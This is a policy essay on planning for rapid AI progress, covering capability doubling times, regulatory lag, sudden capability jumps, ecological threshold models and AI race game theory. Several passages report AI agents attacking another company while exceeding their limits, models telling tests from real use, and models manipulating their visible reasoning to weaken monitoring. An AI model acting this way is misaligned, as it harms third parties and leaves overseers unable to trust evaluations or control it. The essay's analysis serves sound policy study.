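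In AI policy, a low trigger would be less burdensome if officials also decided in advance what would let them raise it. California could count vaccinations, but it is much less clear what an AI regulator could count to show that a given capability had become less dangerous.

### How fast AI is changing

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives a model many software tasks and estimates the task length at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success, measuring length by how long a human expert would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports this figure as the 50 percent time horizon, along with a stricter one for 80 percent success.

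In early 2025 METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, had a 50 percent horizon of around 50 minutes, and that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR also suspected that the horizon had been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but it had only six data points for this. An update in 2026 with more long tasks supported the faster pace. The post nevertheless predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing.

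METR's measurements did not yet show the slowdown in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also consider these capabilities harder to measure than before. According to figures from the news site The Information, cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the doubling time is about 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

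Suppose a government decides that the critical level is a working month, or 160 hours, and needs two years to respond. It should have set its trigger at about 15 hours if the doubling time is seven months, or at two and a half hours if it is four months. If models are now at about 40 hours, they have already passed both triggers. They would reach the critical level in two more doublings, which take 14 months at the slower pace and about 7 at the pace Faisal reports. A working month is an arbitrary choice, but a government that wanted two years' notice would need a critical level of several months of work even at the slower pace.

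The horizon may not measure what a government should worry about. Models are easiest to train on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and most of METR's original tasks were of this kind. For the new update, METR also asked models to design tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. A doubling time for checkable software tasks may not apply to work that needs judgement, and some of the dangers governments worry about may depend on such work.

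In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside AI companies to calculate the length of tasks on which AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting OpenAI's figure for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Extending METR's trend gives estimates 41 and 33 times as high, respectively.

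A gap of this size affects where officials should set a trigger less than it seems to. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, real work would lag the tests by about 20 months at a four-month doubling time. To give two years' notice, the trigger would still have to be set at 1/64 of the critical level, provided officials measured both on the same scale. Naam's other claim, that the gap is growing, matters more to officials. He bases it on OpenAI's horizon at 80 percent success, which grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If the doubling time for real work is seven months and officials have assumed four, a trigger meant to give two years' notice would give three and a half, and they would respond 18 months too soon.

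OpenAI's figures give some support to both sides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight. So the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. Unless researchers had started to hand over easier work, the length of the tasks agents could complete at that modest level of reliability had more than doubled in seven months. But agents that fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks still need supervision, and OpenAI says that people remain central to its research.

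The doubling time may also be getting shorter. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to find out whether AI was speeding up AI research there. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the doubling time halves after officials have set the trigger, they have 12 months instead of 24. If they know about the change beforehand, they have to square the fraction to keep the 24 months, which reduces it from 1/11 to less than 1/100.

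METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. The cause matters for planning because budgets eventually limit spending, whereas a speed-up that comes from AI could produce better AI, which would speed up progress further.

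Outsiders can't settle how much AI is accelerating R&D at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR also warns that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement.

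A careful official could therefore defend any doubling time between about three and a half and seven months, and a longer one for work that needs judgement. If the response takes two years, the trigger would fall between a hundredth and an eleventh of the critical level for doubling times in that three-and-a-half-to-seven-month range.

### How long institutions take

Lawyers call the lag between technology and legislation the pacing problem. Judging by the AI Act, a new EU law on AI takes about 42 months from the first proposal to the earliest provisions taking effect. If the measured quantity doubles every seven months, a trigger for such a law would have to be set at 1/64 of the critical level. If it doubles every four months, the trigger would have to be set at about 1/1,450, and no signpost is reliable that far below the critical level.

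The Act's review cycles add to this. A change may wait almost 12 months for a yearly review, long enough for three doublings at the faster pace. It may wait almost four years for a review of governance, long enough for 12 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 4,000. The Commission can make some changes more quickly, because it can add high-risk uses to an annex without reopening the whole Act. But as *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* points out, only the Commission can start this process. If a national authority notices a problem first, it has to persuade the Commission to act.

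*The closing window for AI governance*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), expects the EU's AI Act to be difficult to amend. Events have partly contradicted this. The Commission proposed changes late in 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and they entered into force in July 2026, so the EU changed the Act much faster than it had written it. However, one of the main changes delayed the duties for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first of those dates is more than six and a half years after the Commission's original draft.

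In this case, politicians lengthened the lead time after adopting the plan, although planners usually treat lead time as a technical estimate, like the time needed to pour concrete. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes the Omnibus proposal as a deregulatory response to geopolitical competition. Its 2024 survey of 29 European experts, conducted before the proposal, found broad agreement that the Act's future would depend more on how authorities implemented and enforced it than on its scope or technical details. Very few of the experts came from industry, but the delay supports their view.

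### Acting in days

An optimist about adaptive planning could reply that legislation is the wrong comparison, because a company can switch off its own system in an afternoon and governments have emergency powers. If the lead time is only days, a doubling time of a few months leaves plenty of time to respond.

The reply is partly right. In July 2026 agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the dates are public:

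| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack takes place | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused part of its training for two weeks | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 46 |

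The dates up to 20 July come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and Axios reported the 18 August announcement in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Nine days is very short compared with a doubling time of four months. AI capabilities barely change in that time, and a pause can gain more. But the attack lasted three days, and it had been over for a week when OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A lead time can be short enough to keep up with AI progress in general but much too long for a particular incident. Incident reporting has the same problem. An EU law for the financial sector requires reports within 72 hours, which is quick for legislation but about as long as this attack lasted.

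Governments can also move fast, as the pandemic showed. California's plan of August 2020 set restrictions county by county, using weekly figures for infections and tests. In December the state went further and imposed regional stay-at-home orders. It could act quickly because it had already taken the time to create a plan, and had the figures, the legal powers and a list of measures in place.

An emergency power over AI would shorten the time it takes to decide, which is only one part of lead time. Officials would still have to learn what a company's unreleased model can do, and if they had no inspectors, they would have to find and train some. They could decide overnight to order a hospital to secure its computers, but its technicians would still need months to do the work.

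Even inside OpenAI, some responses took longer than containing the agents. The company's researchers shifted towards safety work during 2026, and new staff joined them. The time they spent on it rose by 77 percent between January and September, with much of the growth after the July incident.

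## When change comes without warning

A trigger at 1/64 of the critical level gives two years' notice only if the signpost rises to that level gradually. If an AI capability jumps from a hundredth of the critical level to twice that level between one model and the next, the trigger goes off when the capability has already passed the critical level. Such a jump violates adaptive planning's assumption that warning comes before the critical level is reached.

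People who argue about whether AI will change suddenly may have any of four situations in mind:

| Situation | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Fast but smooth growth | A capability doubles every four months | An earlier trigger or a faster response |
| A jump in capability | A new training method takes a model from 20 to 90 percent on a test, with nothing in between | Safeguards that are in place beforehand |
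| Smooth capability, sudden effect | A model gets slightly more reliable each month until long cyberattacks start to work | Watching the capability instead of the effect |
| A jump in the measurements only | A test reaches its ceiling and a harder test replaces it | Better tests |

If a capability really does jump, measuring it beforehand gives planners no warning. In the other situations, they can still get warning by measuring something else, measuring the capability better or acting sooner.

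Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and an AI system has the same independent chance of success at each. At 80 percent per step, the whole attack works about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent it works 12 percent of the time, at 95 percent 36 percent, and at 99 percent 82 percent. Officials who only count successful attacks will see almost none and then a surge, even though tests of the individual steps would show steady improvement.

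The same arithmetic explains much of a debate about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks that small models failed and larger ones could suddenly do. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring had produced many of these jumps. For example, a model that gets one digit of a long sum wrong scores zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, performance improved smoothly with model size.

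This is only partly reassuring. Someone who needs the right sum needs every digit, so usefulness jumped even where capability improved gradually. A smooth measure is also easier to find once you know which ability to look for.

Technology sometimes advances in sudden jumps. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, searched history for them, and its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020) found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the nuclear bomb, measured by energy released per kilogram of explosive. The bomb did not clearly make explosive energy cheaper, so an official who tracked cost might have seen no jump. The project chose many of its trends because somebody had suggested they contained a jump, so we can't use its count to estimate how common jumps are.

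The trend in conventional explosives gave no warning of the atomic bomb, but research in physics did. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, more than six years before the first bomb test. Planners who worry about sudden jumps should therefore watch research as well as performance, though this is difficult when the research is secret.

### A lake that does not recover

Researchers often try out deep-uncertainty methods on an imaginary shallow lake. A town earns money from farms and factories that wash phosphorus into the lake, and too much phosphorus turns the water murky. In a simple version without random variation, the pollution X changes each year according to

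X(t+1) = X(t) + inflow + X²/(1+X²) − bX.

The last term is the pollution that the lake removes naturally, a share b of the total each year. The term before it is recycling, the phosphorus that returns to the water from the lake bed. Recycling is tiny in a clean lake, then rises steeply as pollution increases and levels off. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) defines the critical threshold as the pollution level at which recycling equals removal. Above that level, recycling adds phosphorus faster than the lake removes it.

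If the town stops all inflow, the threshold is where X²/(1+X²) = bX. Dividing by X and rearranging gives bX² − X + b = 0, so

X = (1 ± √(1 − 4b²)) / 2b.

For b = 0.42, the solutions are about 0.54 and 1.84. A lake below 0.54 returns to zero, and a lake above 0.54 ends up at 1.84. Here are two lakes that start on either side of the threshold and receive no further pollution:

| Years without inflow | Lake starting at 0.50 | Lake starting at 0.60 |
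|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 1.67 |

The doomed lake gains only about 0.01 in its first year. Nobody would see that as an emergency, even though the lake can no longer recover by itself.

If b is above 0.5, the formula involves the square root of a negative number, so there is no threshold and the lake always recovers once the inflow stops. If one expert puts b at 0.48 and another at 0.52, that small difference means they disagree about whether a point of no return exists.

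Quinn, Reed and Keller (2017), in *Direct policy search for robust multi-objective management*, studied what the town should do when it is deeply uncertain about such characteristics of the lake. They compared fixed schedules of emissions with rules that set emissions according to the lake's current state. The rules gave better and more robust tradeoffs between the town's income and the risk of crossing the threshold. They also took far less computing to find, because a rule needs only a few numbers rather than one for every year.

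The rules do better because they can protect the lake without the town ever learning b, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the town starts with a clean lake and emits 0.04 a year. Pollution settles at about 0.14 if b is 0.42, but if b is 0.35, it keeps building up and passes the point of no return after 28 years. Now suppose the town stops emitting whenever pollution is above 0.2. It never has to stop if b is 0.42, and if b is 0.35, it first stops after 14 years and the lake stays clear.

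Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared three methods of searching for policies, using the same lake, and found that the more a method accounted for robustness during the search, the more robust its policies were.

All of these analysts knew that the lake had a threshold, because their equation included one, but they were uncertain where it was. Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, recognise the deeper problem that decision makers may not have the right model structure either.

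Suppose the modeller didn't know about recycling and left the term out. With b = 0.42 and an inflow of 0.1 a year, the simulated lake would settle at a harmless 0.24. The lake with recycling would turn murky, because it does so at any steady inflow above about 0.046. The modeller could run ten thousand futures with different values of b, and the simulated lake would settle in all of them. RDM can test a plan only against thresholds that are in the model.

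### Early warnings and false alarms

Ecologists have looked for signs that a system is approaching a threshold, which they could detect without knowing the equation that governs it. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) reviews the idea. Near many thresholds, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Ecologists call this critical slowing down.

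The imaginary lake behaves this way. With b at 0.42 and no inflow, 58 percent of a small disturbance remains after a year. That rises to 85 percent with a steady inflow of 0.04, and to 93 percent at 0.045, just short of the limit. Someone who measured the lake regularly as the inflow rose would see its ups and downs become larger and last longer.

This doesn't help if a single storm washes in enough phosphorus to push the lake over the threshold while it is still recovering quickly from small disturbances. Warning signs can also be false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated systems that could collapse by chance, without any threshold drawing nearer. When they looked only at the runs that had collapsed, they often found the supposed warning signs beforehand. Researchers who test a signal only on famous collapses make the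 same selection and will overestimate the signal's reliability. They also need to test it on systems that could have collapsed but didn't.

These statistics don't work well for AI. They require a long series of measurements of something that fluctuates around a steady level, but AI capabilities have kept rising, and only a few new leading models appear each year. However, critical slowing down is a sign of how strongly changes in a system reinforce themselves, and researchers can try to estimate that directly for AI.

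### Whether AI progress will be continuous

OpenAI once expected AI systems to go from solving toy problems to changing the world in a single moment. Its 2025 *How we think about safety and alignment* argues instead that progress is continuous, and describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The company reasons that if progress were discontinuous, developers could only practise for the big moment by treating today's weak systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. With continuous progress, they can learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching what happens.

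This is close to the argument for adaptive planning and has the same weakness. A long series of harmless releases is good evidence about the next model only if that model is similar to the earlier ones. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* objects that people who wait for visible effects before responding to exponential growth will always respond too late. That is a problem even if progress is perfectly smooth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, calls OpenAI's message about the pace of progress confusing in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* and asks what "continuous" is supposed to mean.

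*Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of a report on AGI safety, suggests one possible meaning of "without warning." The report assumes that general capabilities won't make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort increase continuously. But the summary warns that progress could accelerate so much that people have very little time to notice problems and react. A regulator who checks twice a year may therefore see a big jump even if a developer who adds computing power in small steps and tests after each one sees none.

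OpenAI's chief scientist is now less reassuring. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" than those of the past three. He adds that the company's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise it. He may only mean large gains over several years, which are compatible with continuous progress. But surprises inside the company are a bad sign for officials who rely on forecasts made outside it.

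The main reason to expect extreme acceleration is that AI systems could do AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a world in which AI systems do all of it. Better software then acts like a larger research staff, which improves the software again, on the same chips. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, which Eth and Davidson think could well happen, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last.

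*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more sceptical. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and replacing them with AI systems doesn't supply more of it. In one rough calculation, allowing for this bottleneck cuts the effective returns by about a factor of three, to below one. The article proposes that companies settle the matter with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

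Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have tried to estimate how strong the feedback is now. In their model, AI progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1.

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of better algorithms on capability at about 6.5, with capability measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The remaining factor is how much each extra point raises research effort, and it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

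Cunningham and his co-authors could only roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of roughly 9 percent per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4), well below 15 percent. They consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, but they also think the effect per point is increasing.

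The gap between 9 and 15 percent depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The economists also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold. If research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent, below the rough estimate of 9 percent. If research inputs have also grown faster, the threshold goes back up. As with the lake, plausible values of one parameter put the system on different sides of the threshold.

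Newer evidence from Anthropic points towards stronger feedback. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what staff reported for an earlier model a few months before. In the economists' model, doubling research effort would pass the 15 percent mark if the newer AI model were less than five points better than the earlier one. But these are informal self-reports, and research effort rises proportionally less than staff productivity because research also needs computing power.

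METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is less dramatic and quite sensitive to method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a factor of 1.9 in the main analysis, 1.4 when other developers' models are included, and anything from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9 under other reasonable methods. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

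Feedback that is strong enough today may also weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other process still costs the same. Some improvements are also limited. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and his co-authors therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can help with whatever is holding it back.

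They also think AI will probably speed up narrow, easily checked work before it speeds up most of the economy. A planner who watches employment or productivity might then see nothing unusual while systems for writing software or breaking into computers improve very quickly.

There is also a delay between a better model and the better research it makes possible, because developers have to train, test and deploy each successor. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay together with the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of further progress. A long delay gives officials more time, even if the feedback is strong. The delay itself might therefore be worth monitoring, because a company that halved the time between models could shorten everyone's warning without making its models any better at research.

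### When the measurements fail

Even smooth progress can look like a jump if the test has a ceiling. In May 2026 METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and gave the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours". With the longer tasks of the November update, leading models reached about 40 hours, or a working week. A reader of the headline figures would have seen a plateau and then a leap, but steady growth with a doubling time of four months goes from 16 hours to 40 in just over five months.

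An official with a trigger set at 30 hours would have had no reliable reading between May and November, when it mattered. METR could extend its test because it noticed the ceiling, but each extension is harder than the last, because someone has to measure how long people need for tasks that take weeks and judge answers that a computer can't check.

In half a year, the top score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems have to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles, rose from almost zero to almost 100 percent. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored below 1 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation's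 president called the model "a meaningful step change".

If a government had set a trigger at 80 percent, the same model would have been above or below it on the same day, depending on the software around it. The rule would have to require testing with the best available software, since criminals wouldn't limit themselves to the standard version. At 99.9 percent, the test also can't measure any further progress. Officials need a new test before scores on the old one reach the maximum, and they need to use both for a while so they can compare the scores.

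Secrecy can also create artificial jumps. METR learned that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that, judging only by public models, one could argue that progress jumped once with the Mythos models and otherwise kept its old pace. When the internal models are included, the data show acceleration instead. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the companies.

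Even with access to the companies, measurements are imprecise. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a speed-up above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If measurements are this uncertain, a company can pass a threshold months before anybody is confident that it has. A safer rule would require action once the upper end of the plausible range reached the threshold, though it would cause more false alarms.

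Unlike rivers, AI models can also recognise when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and in 1 percent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5.5 percent. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90 percent of the tests, the measured rate will be 1.9 percent. This signpost would then show a fall of almost two thirds, although the real danger had not changed.

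Evaluators can try to make their tests more realistic or read what a model writes while it reasons. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading the reasoning, but Pachocki reports that the company can depend on it less and less. The models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. A developer that used this method as its main signpost would also need to monitor its reliability and have a plan for when it fails.

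### Putting jumps into the simulation

An analyst who can't predict a jump can still include one in the scenario ensemble. For instance, the leading system's capability could rise tenfold within a month in some of the futures, at a random date and for no stated reason. The analyst would then see how large a jump each policy could survive. A tenfold jump is 3.3 doublings, so if capability normally doubles every four months, the jump removes about 13 months of notice. A trigger set at 1/64 of the critical level would normally give 24 months of notice, so a plan that needs two years could be about 13 months late.

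The results would show which safeguards have to be in place before any trigger is reached. If a policy works in the smooth futures but fails in nearly every future with a jump, lowering the trigger a little won't fix it. The government may have to either pay for the secured servers now or knowingly accept the risk. The simulation can't show how likely the jumps are, so the choice still depends on how much people would pay for protection against something that may never happen.

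This works only for jumps in quantities the analyst has thought of. Pachocki writes that in the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were clearly out of bounds. If an analyst had assumed that AI systems follow either all of their rules or none, none of the simulated futures would have contained that attack.

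## When rivals respond to the plan

An analyst can put a random jump into a simulation because the jump doesn't depend on the policy being tested, but other people's decisions often do. AI companies and foreign governments can read a plan before it takes effect, and some of them gain if it fails. The analyst therefore can't assume that the system won't react to the plan.

Officials don't know how high the sea will be in 2070 or whether China will start a crash programme to build AGI. A scenario ensemble represents both unknowns as ranges of values. This works for the sea, which will reach the same height whichever wall London builds. But when Chinese officials decide whether to start a crash programme, they will consider whether the United States is slowing down, speeding up or restricting chip exports, so the chance that they start one may differ under each American policy. If the analyst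 uses the same range for every policy, the ensemble leaves out the strategic response, meaning the change in other actors' behaviour that the policy causes.

Not knowing how people will behave does less damage when they aren't trying to defeat the plan. The water agency in Southern California couldn't predict how quickly water-saving technology would spread, but households weren't using it to work against the agency, so a range of fixed values for the rate of adoption was good enough. Fixed values mislead when a few actors have a lot at stake and can see what the planner is doing.

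### A game in which acceleration has no regret

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to restrain AI development or accelerate it. The table shows invented payoffs for one country, with its regret in brackets. The same table applies to the other country.

| | Rival restrains | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 (1) | 0 (1) |
| Accelerate | 4 (0) | 1 (0) |

If the analyst treats the rival's move as a fixed scenario, accelerating looks like a perfectly robust policy. It is better by 1 in both columns, so it has zero regret whatever the rival does, and the analyst doesn't need to know how likely either column is. The rival's analyst reaches the same conclusion, and both countries end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

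Regret compares policies within a column, but a country's choice may also affect which column it ends up in. Let r be the chance that the rival restrains if this country restrains, and s the chance that the rival restrains if this country accelerates. Restraint is then worth 3r on average, and acceleration is worth 4s + (1 − s), or 1 + 3s. Restraint is better if

r − s > 1/3.

Officials who disagree about whether the rival will show restraint can therefore ask how much their own choice changes the odds. If the game is played only once, their choice shouldn't change the odds at all, because a self-interested rival does better by accelerating whatever it sees the other country do. The usual reason for a rival to return restraint is that the two countries will play the game again.

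### Restraint backed by a threat

Now suppose the countries play the game every year. Each restrains as long as the other does, but if either accelerates, the other accelerates in every later year. Let d be the continuation factor, the weight of next year's payoff relative to this year's. It is lower if the countries are impatient or if the game may end before next year.

Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which equals 3/(1 − d). A country that accelerates now gets 4 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 4 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good if d is at least 1/3. Two fairly patient countries could therefore restrain themselves without trusting each other or signing an agreement.

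AI may give one side the chance to win for good. Suppose a country that accelerates alone has a chance h each year of gaining a permanent lead, after which it gets 4 every year and its rival gets 0. If both accelerate, assume that neither can get far enough ahead. The threat now deters only to the extent that the gamble might fail, and the condition becomes

d × (1 − h) ≥ 1/3.

A chance of permanent victory (h) makes restraint harder to sustain, as a lower continuation factor (d) does. If d is 0.9, restraint holds until h exceeds 63 percent, and if d is 0.5, until h exceeds 33 percent. These limits are high because the winner gets only 4 a year. If permanent victory is worth 20 a year and d is 0.9, a 10 percent chance is enough to end restraint.

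The threat also depends on monitoring. If the rival takes k years to notice and respond, restraint holds only if (d × (1 − h))^k is at least 1/3. With d at 0.9 and no chance of permanent victory, restraint holds for delays of up to ten years. With a 10 percent chance of permanent victory per year, again worth 4 a year, the limit is five years. Lead time therefore matters here, as it did for rising seas and rapid AI progress, but a rival can try to lengthen it by hiding what it is doing.

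False alarms also lower the value of the arrangement, because one mistake starts a permanent race. If d is 0.9 and there is a 5 percent chance each year that a country wrongly concludes its rival has cheated, the average value falls from 3 a year to about 2.4. A country could instead threaten to accelerate for just a few years, which would reduce the loss from a mistake but also weaken the deterrent.

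### RAND's models of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a similar game to study competition between countries such as the United States and China. Two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets a payoff A, while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to develop AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by c to account for the added danger, which includes misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

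A country that accelerates increases its expected prize by (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If this gain is larger than c, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off at the baseline pace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller than c, the countries are in a coordination game with two stable outcomes. Either both accelerate or both keep to the baseline, which they both prefer.

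Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 percent. The gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. Here is what a country expects to get when the cost of the danger is 10 and when it is 20:

| | Cost of danger 10 | Cost of danger 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 56 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 34 | 24 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |

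With a cost of 20, neither country wants to accelerate first. But each should keep to the baseline only if it is at least 80 percent sure (16/20) that the other will. An analyst who minimised the largest regret would still recommend accelerating, because the regret is at most 4, compared with 16 for the baseline. Agreeing that AI is dangerous may therefore not be enough to stop a race. Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that cooperation requires ways to verify what the other side is doing.

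Governments could also change the prizes. If the loser got 60 instead of 20, perhaps because the winner had to share the technology, the gain from accelerating would fall to 8, and a cost of 10 would be enough to turn the dilemma into a coordination game.

In a second version of the model, the countries choose again each round until one of them develops AGI, and earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. A threat of permanent acceleration can sustain restraint if mutual restraint yields higher interim returns than mutual acceleration and AGI is unlikely in any one round. With the figures above, a cost of 10, and the worked game's 3, 0, 4 and 1 as interim returns, restraint is stable if the chance of AGI is below about 63 percent per round. If the winner's prize is 1,000 instead of 100, the limit falls to about 12 percent. The countries also must not know which round will be the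 last. If they did, neither would have a reason to hold back in that round, so the threat would not deter them in the round before, and the same reasoning would rule out restraint in every earlier round.

The results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, one accelerating country is enough to bring the full cost, even if the careful country develops AGI first, so a country can't make the world safer by holding back alone. If a second accelerating country added more than 16 to each side's cost, restraint would be the best reply to acceleration. In the repeated version, acceleration affects who develops AGI but not when, so restraint doesn't give safety research more time.

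In the model, the countries also agree on every number. Suppose instead that one rates the danger at 10 and the other at 20, and each knows the other's view. The country that rates it at 10 will accelerate whatever the other does. The more worried country then gets 40 by accelerating and 24 by holding back, so one country's lower estimate is enough to make both accelerate. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that different perceptions, private information, more players or an advantage in coming second could change the outcome.

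In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a one-round game between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation can become possible once the model includes risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

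Repeating the game can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model but increases instability in Root's. An analyst who simulates an AI race should therefore try more than one kind of repeated game. Both models reduce the race to two main players, and their equilibria follow from assumed incentives, so they can't show which game the United States and China are playing.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that the threat isn't credible. If so, it wouldn't deter states from accelerating. There may also be no clear moment to carry it out. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither discrete nor observable.

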